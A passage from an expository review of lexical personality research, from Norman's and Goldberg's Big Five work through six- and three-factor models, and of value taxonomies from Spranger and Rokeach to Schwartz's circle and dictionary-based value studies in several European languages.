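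Johnson thinks this Air Force report would have had no influence if Warren Norman had not come across it while working on a self-report version of the rating scales for the Air Force. In 1963 Norman published a similar study in a mainstream journal. He chose the four scales that he thought best represented each factor, collected peer ratings on those 20 scales, and found the same five factors. His design made this likely, because five groups of four scales will produce five factors if the scales group as they did in earlier samples, and he included no scales that could define a sixth. His results showed that the groupings were stable, but his design could not test whether they covered the trait words in the language.

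### Starting again from the dictionary

In 1967, Norman compiled a new list of English personality words to avoid relying on Cattell's selection, and sorted the words by meaning into 75 categories. Digman (1997) says that psychologists virtually ignored the five-factor model until the 1980s, when several rediscovered it.

One of them was Lewis Goldberg, whose studies John and colleagues describe. Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 trait adjectives. He scored each of Norman's 75 categories by combining a person's ratings of the twenty or so words in it, then factor-analysed the scores. The first five factors were the familiar ones. They reappeared under different methods of extraction and rotation, and hardly changed when he rotated more than five factors.

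But Norman had sorted the words by judgement, as Cattell's sorters had. Goldberg therefore repeated the analysis with 475 very common adjectives in 131 clusters of close synonyms (his abstract gives 479 and 133). People rated themselves or their peers, and the two kinds of rating gave almost indistinguishable structures. Saucier and Goldberg later analysed 435 familiar adjectives individually instead of in clusters, and again obtained the five factors.

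This evidence is much stronger than the earlier evidence because the variables no longer depended on Cattell's sorters. But the studies were all in the same language, and their word selection still favored terms for stable dispositions.

Goldberg named the factors the Big Five in 1981 to emphasise how broad each one is. Extraversion, for instance, includes being energetic, bossy, sociable, noisy and enthusiastic. Because each factor summarises many narrower traits, the model does not reduce anyone's personality to five traits, although critics sometimes object that it does. Researchers who need more detail can use the narrower traits instead. Dustin Wood and colleagues (2010) grouped 504 frequently used trait adjectives into 61 clusters for this purpose.

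The new word lists also changed the fifth factor. John had ten judges sort the 300 words of an adjective checklist into the Big Five, and they agreed closely on 112 of them. He then analysed how psychologists had used those 112 words to describe 280 people, and all but one of the words loaded on the expected factor. The fifth factor contained words such as "artistic", "curious" and "original". Words for high culture, such as "civilized" and "polished", did not load substantially on it, and many loaded more highly on conscientiousness. John and colleagues call the old label, Culture, a historical accident, and most researchers now use Intellect or Openness.

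Questionnaires also supported the Big Five, but this evidence was not fully independent of the lexical studies. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, who developed the best-known Big Five questionnaire, the NEO Personality Inventory, began by looking for clusters in Cattell's 16PF. Their first scales measured neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability), extraversion and openness. They added agreeableness and conscientiousness in the 1980s, after other researchers pointed them to the lexical results.

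### The five factors outside English

Saucier (2005) argues that many different structures might survive the translation of a questionnaire, especially if researchers rotate the results towards the pattern they expect. Lexical studies in other languages are a stricter test of the five factors.

The clearest replication of the Big Five up to that time came from Fritz Ostendorf's study of about 450 adjectives from the German list he had helped compile. He also gave the same people German translations of English questionnaires, so he could correlate the German factors with the English ones instead of judging their similarity by eye.

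In Dutch, too, only five factors held up across different samples and selections of words, but the fifth was mainly about being unconventional and rebellious. John and colleagues trace this to the rules for selecting words. The Dutch team had excluded words for intellect and talent, which the German team had deliberately included. An Italian team that followed the Dutch rules found a similar fifth factor. A second Italian team started from the same vocabulary but found different factors. Because studies of the same language can disagree, a difference between languages may not reflect any difference between their speakers.

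In Hungarian, agreeableness split in two, and no intellect factor appeared until the researchers rotated six factors. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) describes a similar pattern across six European studies. Conscientiousness replicated well, but extraversion and agreeableness often split into two factors, and emotional stability and intellect often did not form coherent factors.

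Translation adds its own errors. A list of words for German extraversion included "temperamental", probably a mistranslation of *temperamentvoll*, which means lively. In one study, bilinguals gave descriptions in English and German two weeks apart. An adjective and its translation correlated 0.52 on average, and a few pairs had a correlation close to zero.

Such errors lower the congruence between factors. Willem Hofstee and colleagues compared English, Dutch and German on 126 words that they thought they could match. All but one of the coefficients for corresponding factors exceeded 0.70, which they found disappointing. John and Srivastava corrected the figures for imperfect replication of factors within each language and obtained 0.84 to 0.93 for English and German. The correction is reasonable, but it estimates how similar the factors would be if each language's own structure were perfectly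 stable. The usual thresholds for a match apply to uncorrected coefficients, and 0.70 is below them.

### Six factors or three

Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, proposed that researchers had been extracting one factor too few. They compared the six-factor solutions from lexical studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and found similar content in all seven languages. The additional factor was Honesty-Humility.

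Adding the sixth factor changed some of the other five. Ashton and colleagues describe agreeableness in the six-factor model as contrasting gentleness and patience with anger and ill temper. In the Big Five, a bad temper counts more towards low emotional stability. Emotionality, the new counterpart of emotional stability, covers anxiety, vulnerability and sentimentality, but not anger. Conscientiousness covers organisation and discipline but excludes moral conscience.

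English may be less of an exception than the earlier studies suggested. In Ashton's *A Hierarchical Analysis of 1,710 English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, 310 people rated themselves on Goldberg's long list. The five-factor solution resembled the Big Five, but agreeableness and emotional stability were rotated towards the positions they have in other languages. Because the study had over five times as many words as people, the individual loadings cannot be very precise.

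De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, came to a very different conclusion. They took 14 taxonomies from 12 languages and extracted one factor from each, then two, and so on up to six. This gave 21 factors per taxonomy (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 294 in all. They compared all 91 pairs of taxonomies, using the words each pair shared.

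Before calculating congruence, they applied Procrustes rotation, which turns one set of axes to match another as closely as possible. A poor match therefore could not be explained by differences in where researchers had placed the axes. On average, the three-factor solutions replicated, but those with more factors did not.

The result applies to the average pair of languages, so particular pairs, such as English and German, may still match well. It also depends on the quality of the translations. Ashton and Lee disputed the conclusion, and Barelds, Mlačić and colleagues replied in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010). The two sides disagreed about how to interpret the coefficients and whether Honesty-Humility is distinct from agreeableness.

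De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, who favored three factors, then tried a different method. For *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, they translated the words from 11 lexical studies into English and merged the data into one table of 7,104 people and 1,993 trait terms. They judged three factors most likely to be universal and named them Affiliation, Dynamism and Order, which correspond roughly to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness.

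The rival models are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because the smaller ones can appear when fewer components are extracted in the same analysis. *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* shows this with 559 people's self-ratings on 449 words. A single component mainly separates desirable from undesirable characteristics. With two, one concerns self-regulation in social life and the other concerns dynamism. With three, the components closely resemble De Raad's, and a fourth adds emotional stability. Peabody and Goldberg had similarly found in 1989 that the three largest factors matched very closely across their data sets, while the smaller ones matched less closely.

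Smaller sets of factors replicate better across languages, but researchers can still use five or six factors in a language where those are stable. The number of factors is therefore partly a choice about how much detail to keep, so it is misleading to say that lexical research has discovered how many dimensions personality has.

### A recent study from start to finish

*Taxonomy and structure of the Romanian personality lexicon* (Burtăverde and De Raad, 2019) applies the current procedure to Romanian, which nobody had studied in this way. Two judges independently read a dictionary of 67,000 entries, and the study kept the 1,746 adjectives that both had selected. Ten more judges sorted these into categories over six months. A word counted as typical of a category if at least six of the ten put it there. The judges classed 412 words as dispositions, and 515 people, most of them women recruited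 through social networks, rated themselves on those words.

The results support nearly every model to some degree. The two- and three-factor solutions matched those from other languages. The five-factor solution resembled the Big Five, with a fifth factor of rebelliousness like the Dutch one. The six-factor solution included Honesty-Humility only in a weak form. Burtăverde and De Raad also asked another 218 people to complete a questionnaire for the six-factor model and scales made from the Romanian factors. The two sets of scales did not match one to one.

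Researchers have studied more than 30 languages with the lexical approach, but about two thirds of them are Indo-European and most are spoken in Europe. Mai and Church extended it to Vietnamese in 2023, and Garrashi, De Raad and Barelds to Swahili in 2024. Neither language is Indo-European, so they are a harder test of universality than another language from that family would be.

### Factor analysis, adjectives and the missing judgements

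In 1995 Jack Block published a long critique of the Big Five. He objected to the reliance on lay language and argued that researchers had largely predetermined the factors by their choice of variables. He also argued that scientists should not use factor analysis to decide which concepts their science uses.

Goldberg's return to the dictionary answers the part of this objection about Cattell's list, but the Dutch and Italian results support the broader point. The choice of statistical technique seems to matter much less. Burtăverde and De Raad compared PCA with a common form of factor analysis, and the corresponding factors correlated 0.99. Factors from varimax and an oblique rotation correlated above 0.95.

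Deciding how many factors to keep is harder. *Big Two Supplemental Tables* lists the eigenvalues from a Polish study of 287 adjectives as 9.41, 7.98, 4.47, 4.17, 3.23, 2.58, 1.93 and 1.85, followed by two slightly lower values. The largest drop comes after the second factor, and the values level off only after the sixth, so they give no particular reason to keep five.

The restriction to adjectives has also drawn criticism. Of the 10,920 German words for describing people mentioned earlier, fewer than half were adjectives. Many of the nouns, such as "cynic" and "cynicism", have a matching adjective, so excluding them loses less than it might seem. But Swahili has few adjectives for traits, so a study limited to them would miss most of what its speakers can say about one another.

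The exclusion of evaluative words probably affects the results more. The Romanian judges put 412 adjectives under dispositions and 764 under social aspects, and none of the 764 went into the analysis. They included 264 pure evaluations and 70 words for attitudes and worldviews. Burtăverde and De Raad then dropped another 34 words, such as the Romanian for "slanderous", because people rated themselves so low on them that the words seemed to express mainly evaluation. Restriction of range is a statistical reason to drop these words, but doing so also removes much of the language's vocabulary for condemning people.

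Studies that include words for evaluations and temporary states find additional factors. In Hebrew, for example, Moshe Almagor and colleagues obtained versions of the Big Five plus two factors that they named Positive Valence and Negative Valence. Some researchers would have interpreted one of these two as intellect, since it is defined by words such as "sophisticated", "sharp" and "knowledgeable".

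Saucier, in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, examined studies that used wide selections of words in Chinese, English, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. Six factors recurred, and Ashton's six-factor model captured their content better than the Big Five. The sixth factor was Negative Valence instead of the Honesty-Humility in Ashton's model, but Saucier argued that both emphasise immoral or amoral behaviour. Narrow and wide selections of words thus both point to a moral dimension that the Big Five does not separate out.

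### Do important traits have more words?

All these studies assume the lexical hypothesis, which few researchers have tested. In *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (2015), Wood examined three versions of the claim that socially important traits are more densely represented in English. He had American participants rate the importance of 498 common words for describing people.

Wood (2020), a different author with the same surname, reported mixed results. More important words did not have more synonyms, but they correlated more highly with other words and were more likely to have high loadings on the principal components.

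The first result undermines the argument that having many near-synonyms for a word like "honest" shows that the attribute matters. The second is more encouraging for the method, because it suggests that the analysis does pick out words people care about. But important words may also be strongly approving or disapproving. If raters give the people they like every favourable description, those words will correlate for that reason alone.

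Frequency of use is a better indicator of importance, at least in free description. In *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*, participants described people they knew in their own words, using 624 different adjectives. They more often used the adjectives that other people later rated as more important. This supports the idea that speakers rely on words for what matters to them, but it does not show that a language has more words for those things.

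## 1931 to 1992: value lists drawn up by theorists

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists took their categories of values from philosophy, one another's lists or arguments about what people need, rather than from a dictionary. They then wrote questionnaires to measure those values.

### Spranger's six types

Gordon Allport published one of these questionnaires with Philip Vernon in 1931, five years before his list of trait words appeared. The Study of Values measured Spranger's six types of person. The theoretical type looks for truth, the economic type for what is useful, and the aesthetic type for form and harmony. The social type loves people, the political type wants power, and the religious type seeks unity. Spranger meant the types as pure cases for judging how far a person has organised life around a single concern, and he did not think that anyone fits one perfectly.

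The test consisted of 45 questions about attitudes and interests. Homant (1967) points out in *The Meaning and Ranking of Values* that the researcher has to infer a value from the answers. Someone who would rather read about science than about business may value truth, or may just find business dull. Still, scores differed between occupations in plausible ways. Engineers scored relatively high on the theoretical and economic scales, clergymen on the religious and social ones, and artists on the aesthetic one. This suggests that the scales measured something real, but the test could not detect values outside its six scales.

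Other theorists drew up their own lists, and by 1940 the psychologist Wickert was able to analyse 73 of them and reduce them to nine values, including freedom, security and workmanship. The philosopher Charles Morris described 13 "ways to live" in one paragraph apiece and asked people how much they liked each one. The first paragraph recommended moderation, good manners, friendship without easy intimacy, and slow social change, so a high rating did not show which of these had appealed to the reader.

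### Rokeach's thirty-six values

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach instead named values with single words and short phrases, and asked people directly how important those values were to them. He defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end state of existence, is personally and socially preferable to the alternatives. He called the end states terminal values (such as freedom, equality and a world at peace) and the ways of behaving instrumental values (such as being courageous or forgiving). Respondents ranked the values in each list by importance as guiding principles in their lives.

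Homant, whose master's thesis Rokeach supervised, reports that the lists began with 12 values each and that Rokeach then expanded them to 18, with a short explanation beside each value. Rokeach presented the finished survey in his 1973 book *The Nature of Human Values*.

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, names three sources for the 36 values: the literature, interviews with people in Michigan, and personality-trait words, which made the list partly lexical. The instrumental half still resembles a list of personality traits. The version in *Psychological Self-Help* includes intellectual, helpful, obedient, capable, logical, courageous, imaginative and clean, all of which could describe a person's behaviour.

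Schwartz does not identify the trait words. They were probably the 555 that Norman Anderson published in 1968 with ratings of how likeable each made a person seem. That would connect Rokeach to Allport and Odbert. But Homant was already using a list of 18 instrumental values in 1967, so the earliest versions of the list cannot have started from Anderson's article.

Rokeach described his selection as intuitive. He looked for values that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible with one another. Lexical researchers do the reverse when they keep clusters of near-synonyms. Rokeach later concluded from analyses of his survey that the 36 values probably could not be reduced to a smaller number of factors, which was to be expected because he had selected them for their low correlations.

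Ranking made it even harder for factors to appear. The ranks in a list of 18 always add up to 171, so a respondent can move one value up only by moving at least one other down. If all the values vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/17, or about −0.06, whatever people's priorities are. Like ipsatized ratings, ranks hide any difference in how much people value things overall.

The survey was nevertheless useful for comparing groups. Rokeach found that equality ranked third among Black American men, twelfth among white American men and fourteenth among a sample of 153 white policemen. He also counted references to terminal values in political writing. In Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*, freedom was the most frequent of 17 values and equality the least frequent. Their positions were reversed in Lenin's *Collected Works*.

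Such comparisons assume that people understand the words in the same way. Homant tested this with 264 students. Some wrote down what each value meant to them, and others rated it on scales such as good to bad and strong to weak. He compared how much they agreed on the values with how much they agreed on ordinary words of similar frequency. The students agreed on the connotations of both kinds of value. They also tended to agree on what the instrumental values referred to, but agreed less on the terminal values. Two people who both rank freedom first may therefore mean different things by it.

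In 1985 Braithwaite and Law found that Rokeach's survey covered values fairly well but left out physical well-being, individual rights, thriftiness and carefreeness. They recommended ratings instead of rankings, and several items for each value instead of one. Single items can be unstable. When people repeated the survey after five weeks, the correlation between their two rankings ranged from 0.40 for wisdom to 0.87 for salvation. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, 2018) excluded both this survey and the Study of Values from its main analysis because their reliability was too low.

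### Schwartz's ten types

Schwartz wanted to explain the categories as well as list them. In his 1992 theory, values are desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. The kind of motivation a value expresses distinguishes it from other values.

Schwartz argued that every society must meet three requirements: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. People turn these requirements into conscious goals and name them so they can communicate about them. This comes close to the lexical hypothesis, but Schwartz derived his categories from the requirements rather than the names.

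Conformity, for example, follows from the need for people to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group. Self-direction follows from an individual's need for mastery and from the autonomy that social interaction requires. The table gives all ten types.

| Type | Central goal | Examples | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Interaction, group |
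| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Interaction, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Enjoying life | Biological |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life | Biological |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom | Biological, interaction |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice | Biological, group |
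| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Helpful, honest | All three |
| Tradition | Acceptance of cultural and religious customs | Humble, devout | Group |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others | Politeness, obedient | Interaction, group |
| Security | Safety and stability | Social order, clean | All three |

This derivation makes it plausible that each type exists in every society, but it is much less convincing as an argument that there are exactly ten. Schwartz was unsure whether the three requirements could also produce an eleventh type, spirituality, and treated that as an empirical question.

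### The circle

Schwartz also predicted which types of value would conflict and which would be compatible, since pursuing one value affects the pursuit of others. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking personal success often leaves less time to help people. Tradition conflicts with stimulation, since people who follow inherited customs tend to avoid novelty. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both involve behaviour that one's close group approves of.

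These relations form a circle that runs from power through achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Next come conformity and tradition, which share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Security follows and borders on power. Each neighbouring pair shares some motivation. For instance, power and achievement both concern social esteem, and stimulation and self-direction both involve an interest in novelty.

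Two broad oppositions summarise the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz regarded the circle as a continuum and its divisions as a matter of convenience. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into nineteen narrower values, for example by separating self-direction in thought from self-direction in action. Their questionnaire measured fifteen of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of 49 cultural groups, and in the analysis across groups the values fell in exactly the predicted order. The theory allows both ten and nineteen values, so neither number is a discovery about how many values people have.

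### From ratings to a map

To test the theory, Schwartz wrote a survey of 56 values, 52 for the ten types and four for a possible spirituality type. He included 21 of Rokeach's values and consulted other questionnaires, texts on comparative religion, and Muslim and Druze scholars. Respondents rated each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not important), or −1 if it was opposed to their values. Before rating each list, they chose the most and least important values on it, which encouraged them to use the scale in similar ways.

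Schwartz's survey presented 30 values as nouns and 26 as adjectives. The grammatical form seems to have made little difference. In a 1989 study that Schwartz cites, Weishut asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 16 values in both forms and got virtually the same results. Schwartz also found no separation between terminal and instrumental values, and dropped the distinction from his definition of values.

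The 56 values form 1,540 pairs, each with its own correlation. Schwartz used Smallest Space Analysis (SSA) to turn these correlations into a map for each sample. SSA places each value as a point on a plane so that, as far as possible, pairs with higher correlations lie closer together. It tries to reproduce the order of the correlations and ignores their exact size.

In the earlier four-word example, SSA would put kindness beside helpfulness and success beside wealth, with the two pairs far apart even though kindness and success correlate positively, at 0.1. Likewise, values on opposite sides of Schwartz's map need not correlate negatively. They only have to be less closely related than other pairs, so their distance on the map is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks.

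Schwartz then drew boundaries around the values he had assigned to each type, and lines from the centre that divided the map into wedges. He generally counted a region as confirming a type if at least 70 percent of the values in it were ones he had expected there. This method avoids the need to decide where to place the axes, as in factor analysis, but the researcher still has to place the boundaries, and does so knowing which result the theory predicts. As a precaution, at least two judges also searched each map for groupings that the theory did not predict.

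By 1993 Schwartz had results from 97 samples in 44 countries, covering 25,863 people, mostly schoolteachers and university students. One of the two broad oppositions appeared in 96 of the samples and the other in 94. The ten types were less distinct. All ten had their own regions in only 29 percent of samples, though in 84 percent each type either had its own region or shared one with a predicted neighbour.

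Schwartz measured how well the order of the value types in each sample fitted his theory by counting the swaps of adjacent types needed to match it. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. All but one sample fitted significantly better than a random order would, but beating chance is a low standard for a theory this detailed. The fit was somewhat better in Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Schwartz had also already changed the theory once to fit the data, by placing tradition outside conformity.

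### Comparing countries

Using one set of categories for every country let researchers compare scores directly, which they cannot do with a separate taxonomy for each language. Schwartz scored only the 45 values whose positions on the maps showed that they meant nearly the same thing across cultures. He left out "self-respect" because it appeared among the achievement values in only 36 percent of samples.

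Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used these scores to compare 63 nations, after correcting for differences in how people used the scale. Benevolence ranked first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. In 83 percent of the samples, the order of values correlated at least 0.80 with the average order. A high score for benevolence therefore does little to distinguish a country from others unless it is higher than usual.

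### Checks for missing values

Schwartz knew that his list might be incomplete and checked it in several ways. He could place almost every item from other researchers' value lists in one of his ten types. But he had drawn on some of those lists, so the overlap is not independent evidence. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues found in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* that Rokeach's items reliably measure eight of the ten types, but this is not independent evidence either, for the same reason.

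A better check was to let local researchers add values they thought were missing. In the 19 samples where they did so, nearly all the additions fell into the expected regions, such as chastity in tradition. The exception was four values about good citizenship, which formed their own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. Schwartz and Bardi later reported that additions from 18 countries had also revealed no new type. Schwartz also rejected spirituality as a universal type because it formed a distinct region in only 42 percent of samples.

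He also looked for gaps in the maps. The full set of values left no large gaps, but when he removed all the values in one of the four broad groups, an empty area appeared where they had been. This suggests that no large part of the circle is missing. The test cannot rule out values that do not belong on the circle, because SSA places every value somewhere on the plane, even one that varies for reasons unrelated to the two oppositions.

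Schwartz called these checks suggestive, not definitive. The local researchers could add only values that occurred to them, and they had the existing 56 in front of them. Lexical researchers later challenged the list with words they had collected without reference to the ten types, and Schwartz defended it.

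## 2002 to 2012: the first value taxonomies taken from dictionaries

In 2002 the Estonian psychologists Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik published the first lexical study of values. They argued that translating one questionnaire into many languages, as Schwartz had done, was a poor way to find values specific to one culture. Over the next ten years, other psychologists studied German, Northern Sotho, Dutch and Spanish in the same way, and Creţu and colleagues added Romanian in 2012.

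### Seventy-eight Estonian words

Aavik and Allik identified 560 Estonian words related to values. They recommended nouns, arguing that people usually think of values in that form. They cut the list to 78 words in several steps, and 294 people rated how far each word was a guiding principle in their lives. PCA produced six components: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation.

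The short list gave them almost four respondents per word, a better ratio than in any of the later European studies. But they had discarded 86 percent of the value words before collecting any ratings, and a theme left with only one or two words cannot form its own component.

The six components were related to one another, and all of them loaded on a single broader dimension, as one would expect if some people rate every value as more important than other people do.

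Aavik and Allik also compared their components with Schwartz's survey. The correlations were moderate, and each Estonian component was related to several of Schwartz's types. Some components could hardly be predicted from his survey, so they concluded that it did not fully represent Estonian values. They did find his two broad oppositions at a higher level, so their results differed from his in the finer categories.

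The data do not establish that the remainder was cultural. Two questionnaires can correlate moderately because they group the same values differently, or because their scales are unreliable. A study of one country cannot separate these explanations from a real difference between Estonians and other people.

### Renner's German and Northern Sotho lists

The Austrian psychologist Walter Renner kept far more words. According to the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) record of his project, the first round began with two raters extracting value words from a German lexicon, and six other judges revised the list to 621 nouns and 559 adjectives. Then 194 people rated the words as guiding motives in their lives on an 11-point scale. The nouns and the adjectives yielded the same five factors, which Renner called Harmony, Intellectualism, Religiosity, Societal Adjustment and Power. There were three times as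 many nouns as people, so the individual loadings must have been very imprecise.

In *Human values*, Renner (2003) had a larger sample of 456 people rate a shorter list of 383 nouns and 299 adjectives. The nouns again gave five factors, now called Balance, Intellectualism, Conservatism, Salvation and Profit. The adjectives gave only four, without Conservatism. Later comparisons with Dutch, such as *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values*, use 456 people's ratings of 496 German words, presumably because nouns and adjectives with the same root had been merged.

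Renner treated the nouns as terminal values and the adjectives as instrumental ones. Since the factors were so similar, he concluded that people do not distinguish between the two kinds. Schwartz had reached the same conclusion by a different method. Renner's test is weaker because grammar is a poor guide to Rokeach's distinction. For example, "honesty" is a noun, but it names a way of behaving.

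The factor names kept changing. Renner next developed a questionnaire with scales for Intellectualism, Harmony, Religiosity, Materialism and Conservatism. Judging by the names, Power had become Profit and then Materialism, although wanting to command people is quite different from wanting to own things.

The questionnaire did distinguish between groups. Renner gave it to priests and nuns, people doing community service, psychology students, economics students, prisoners, and drivers fined for drunk driving, with 30 people in each group. Most of his predictions about their values held. He also gave it three times to 142 people, mostly students. Their ratings of Religiosity and Conservatism stayed highly stable, while their ratings on Harmony, Materialism and Intellectualism tended to shift with the situation. Those shifts fit poorly with the usual definition of values in psychology, which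 treats them as enduring.

Renner claimed that his taxonomy was more comprehensive than earlier ones and reflected values specific to German-speaking countries. To support the second claim he needed another language, and he studied one in the same year. Renner, Peltzer and Phaswana (2003), in *The structure of values among Northern Sotho speaking people in South Africa*, used 138 nouns because they considered the language to have no adjectives. They found five factors, in which religion and social commitment played a larger part than in German, and religious concerns correlated with social ones. They interpreted most of the structure as expressing the religious and collective values of traditional African culture.

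This may well be right, but the Northern Sotho list was little more than a third the length of the German noun list. If the shorter list contained proportionally more religious words, religion would have taken up more of the structure regardless of what the respondents valued.

### The Dutch list

Boele de Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven published the largest of these studies in 2008. They found 4,659 Dutch words relevant to values and reduced them to 641. Seventy of the 641 were synonyms of Schwartz's values, but 25 of his words had no direct synonym on the list, so De Raad and Van Oudenhoven added those for comparison.

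Surprisingly, the list had no equivalent for 25 of Schwartz's terms, even though it was meant to be nearly exhaustive. This is perhaps partly because Schwartz used phrases such as "a varied life", which a search for single words will miss.

The 634 respondents rated how far each value was a guiding principle in their own life or someone else's. PCA of the 641 lexical words gave eight factors. The table leaves out Northern Sotho and Romanian.

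| Language | Words rated | People | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 78 | 294 | Benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism, self-realisation |
| German (nouns) | 383 | 456 | Balance, Intellectualism, Conservatism, Salvation, Profit |
| Dutch | 641, plus 25 from Schwartz | 634 | Eight, including Benevolence, Love and happiness, Competence, Organization and achievement, Status and comfort, Spirituality, Family and tradition |
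| Spanish | 566 | 532 | Social recognition, Competence, Love and happiness, Benevolence, Equilibrium, Family, Idealism |

Four of the Dutch factors (Benevolence, Love and happiness, Competence, and Organization and achievement) were related to factors in the Estonian, Austrian or Schwartz systems, but none had a one-to-one counterpart. The Dutch and Spanish factors look more alike, but De Raad worked on both studies and the two teams followed similar procedures, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation.

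### From 31,428 Spanish words to 566

Morales-Vives and colleagues (2012) described in particular detail how they selected the Spanish words. They started from a database of common words instead of a dictionary.

| Step | Who decided | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| Take common words of 3 to 12 letters | Compilers of the database | 31,428 |
| Remove words unrelated to human behaviour or thought, such as names of physical objects | One researcher | 9,762 |
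| Remove words that clearly name no value, such as those with negative connotations | The same researcher | 2,356 |
| Remove words that all the judges reject | Three judges | 952 |
| Remove words with low ratings as values | Eight judges | 650 |
| Remove synonyms | Two judges | 566 |

The limit of 12 letters was meant to exclude learned words that most people do not use, but it also removed some of the most familiar value nouns in Spanish, including *responsabilidad* (responsibility, 15 letters), *espiritualidad* (spirituality, 14) and *independencia* (independence, 13). A shorter word from the same family, such as *responsable*, could still represent the idea.

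One researcher made the next two cuts alone and, despite trying not to be too strict, removed 94 percent of all the words the team discarded. Nobody checked these decisions, so we cannot tell how many of the discarded words another reader would have kept.

Next, three judges marked whether each remaining word was a value, defined as "what people find important". A word was kept if at least one judge marked it as a value. The judges had to prefer nouns unless another form was more natural. For instance, "communication" or "to communicate" expresses a value better than "communicator", and "admiration" better than "admirer".

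Eight judges then rated how far they agreed that each of the 952 words described a value, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The team kept words whose ratings added up to at least 24, which meant the judges were at least neutral on average. The mean total was 27.1, or about 3.4 per judge, so even after four rounds of selection the judges agreed only slightly that the typical word described a value.

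Finally, two judges removed 84 words as synonyms of others. This shortened the questionnaire but also shrank the clusters of near-synonyms that the lexical hypothesis relies on.

### Seven factors, three of them unstable

Students rated the 566 words in class on a 5-point scale for how important each value was to them, meaning how far it guided them.

The first unrotated component accounted for 17 percent of the variance, which again suggests a general tendency to call things important. The two largest eigenvalues were 96.1 and 38.9, and the next eight declined gradually from 16.9 to 6.3, without a clear break after the seventh. Random ratings of 566 words by 532 people would give a largest eigenvalue of about 4.1. All ten eigenvalues exceed this, so a comparison with chance does not support stopping at seven factors either. Morales-Vives and colleagues chose seven mainly because they could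 not interpret some of the factors in the larger solutions.

They also split the data randomly into two subsets and calculated the congruence of the factors between them. A dash means the solution had no such factor.

| Factor | Seven factors | Six factors | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Competence | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Love and happiness | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
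| Benevolence | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Equilibrium | 0.74 | – | – |
| Idealism | 0.67 | – | – |
| Idealism and equilibrium | – | 0.56 | – |
| Family | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The five-factor and seven-factor solutions were about equally stable, and the team kept the seven-factor one because it included additional values. However, Equilibrium, Idealism and Family fell below the usual minimum of 0.80 for a match, even within one sample of Spanish students.

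Those three factors are also the main evidence that Schwartz's list leaves out Spanish values. To test this, the team chose words from their own list to represent the other systems: 116 for the Dutch factors, 88 for Schwartz's types, 47 for the Austrian factors and 43 for the Estonian ones. They then calculated multiple correlations, which measure how well the best weighted combination of one system's scales predicts a factor in another. The Spanish factors predicted every factor in the other systems well, with multiple correlations from 0.76 to 0.95. Schwartz's types predicted Equilibrium only moderately, and none of them correlated highly with Family or Idealism.

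Morales-Vives and colleagues inferred that Schwartz's types do not cover the full range of Spanish values. But an unstable factor contains more noise, which no other system can predict. The comparison also favoured the Spanish system, because its factors came from the same 566 words and the same ratings as the stand-ins for the other systems. The Dutch system predicted the Spanish factors better than the Estonian and Austrian systems did, but it was also represented by more than twice as many words.

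One of the stable factors, love and happiness, does not fit Schwartz's model well. It combines friendship and affection, which he places under benevolence, with fun and enjoyment, which he places under hedonism. The Spanish team regarded these values as conflicting in his system and suggested that Spaniards might not see a contradiction between them. The statistical method could also explain the combination, because the seven factors came from raw ratings, in which a general tendency to rate everything high can hide a conflict.

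The team did correct for this tendency when they extracted only two components to compare with Schwartz's circle. One axis ran from justice and solidarity to popularity and success, much like Schwartz's opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The other ran from competence and perseverance to love and good mood, and the Dutch study had found a similar opposition between duty and happiness. Schwartz's second opposition, between openness and conservation, did not appear. His Universalism and Security were almost in the same place, although they are well apart on his circle. This mismatch with Schwartz's model is harder to dismiss than the evidence from the three unstable factors.

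### How the rules for selecting words affect the factors

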